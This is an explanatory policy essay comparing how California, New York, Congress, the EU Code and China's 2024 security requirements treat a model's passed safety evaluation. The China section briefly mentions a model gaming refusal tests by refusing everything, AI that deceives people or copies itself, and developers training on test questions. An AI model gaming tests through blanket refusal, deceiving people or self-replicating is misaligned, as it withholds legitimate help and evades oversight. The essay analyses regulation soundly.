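California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives no direct legal effect to a passed evaluation. Large developers must publish a framework describing their danger thresholds and how they use assessments to decide whether to deploy a model. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, but no state official has to agree with the conclusions.

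California's law does punish a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer decides what counts as a pass. If the hospital model's developer had written that it would not release a model that solved more than 15 puzzles, releasing one that solved 20 could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The company chose the limit of 15 itself, and it can change the limit if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

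New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have defended itself in court with a convincing set of passed evaluations, though a weak set could have been evidence of negligence. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

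Proposals in Congress mostly give the government power to block models or shut them down. The bipartisan bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under either proposal, a developer could release a model until the government intervened, and a passed evaluation would matter only as a reason for the government not to intervene.

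The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, goes further by forbidding developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing program. Developers would have to submit to the tests but would not have to reach a particular score. The program would produce the evidence that a license needs, but the bill does not specify how to use it.

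The Senate draft would also override the state laws, and a House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode these laws without requiring developers to publish their assessments, Americans could have less information about why a company considered its model safe than Californians have now.

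### China's pass marks

China ties tests to permission more directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes any general chatbot. Officials call this a filing rather than a license, but a company can't properly launch without it. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had listed 346 registered services.

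*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document, set the pass marks until a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, then sample from them and from two smaller sets.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out prohibited content | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
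| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The test in the last row is a clever addition because it catches a model that would do perfectly on the first two tests by refusing everything. Few evaluations of dangerous capabilities have an equally simple check against a meaningless pass.

The 31 risks include undermining state power, promoting ethnic hatred, discrimination, infringing copyright and leaking personal information. The document also told companies to pay attention to the possibility that AI could deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. A model that answered political questions acceptably could therefore qualify even if it was very good at hacking into hospitals.

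The pass marks are also far too loose for catastrophic harms. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 10% of the time would pass the first test about half the time, and a user who asked it ten such questions would have a 65% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer. This standard may still be reasonable for most of the 31 risks, because one unacceptable answer usually does limited harm and the company can correct the service while it is running.

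The tests are also easier to interpret, because they measure what the model does when people ask it questions, and testers don't have to show that it lacks an ability. But users can still disguise a forbidden request, and companies can train a model on the test questions, so officials run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that regulators were questioning models directly, and that one company had failed its first attempt without getting a clear explanation, so the decisions weren't fully predictable even though the pass marks had been published.

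### Which rules give a reason

These regimes differ as much in whether anybody has to explain a pass as in what the pass does.

| Regime | Effect of a pass | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | A score below the threshold avoids the review | None in public; the threshold is classified |
| US clearances in 2026 | Release followed tests and talks; the White House denies giving permission | None published |
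| EU Code of Practice | Supports the developer's own decision to release | A written justification, with safety margins, for the AI Office |
| California | None | A public summary of the developer's assessment |
| China | Necessary for a public service | Public pass marks, with no derivation in the 2024 document |

Executive Order 14409, as written, is closest to the trigger-only view, because a high score leads to a review and no score earns approval. The congressional proposals for blocking or shutting down models have the same structure. Because these proposals allow release by default, their drafters didn't have to decide whether a pass can justify release, so the proposals don't show that the drafters think it never can.

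The EU Code expresses the opposing view most fully. Under the Code, a pass can be a reason to go ahead if the developer adds a safety margin and a supporting argument, but the developer doesn't have to convince an authority first. China does require an authority's permission, but its document gives no reason for setting the pass mark at 90% rather than 80% or 99%, and it sets no pass mark for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

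The American clearances are the hardest to classify. The stated ground for Anthropic's clearance was safeguards, which fits the trigger-only view because a danger led to a restriction and something other than a pass ended it. OpenAI claimed that its model stayed below a threshold, the government ran its own tests, and release followed within two weeks. If those tests persuaded officials, a pass helped justify the release, but the officials have not said what the model passed.
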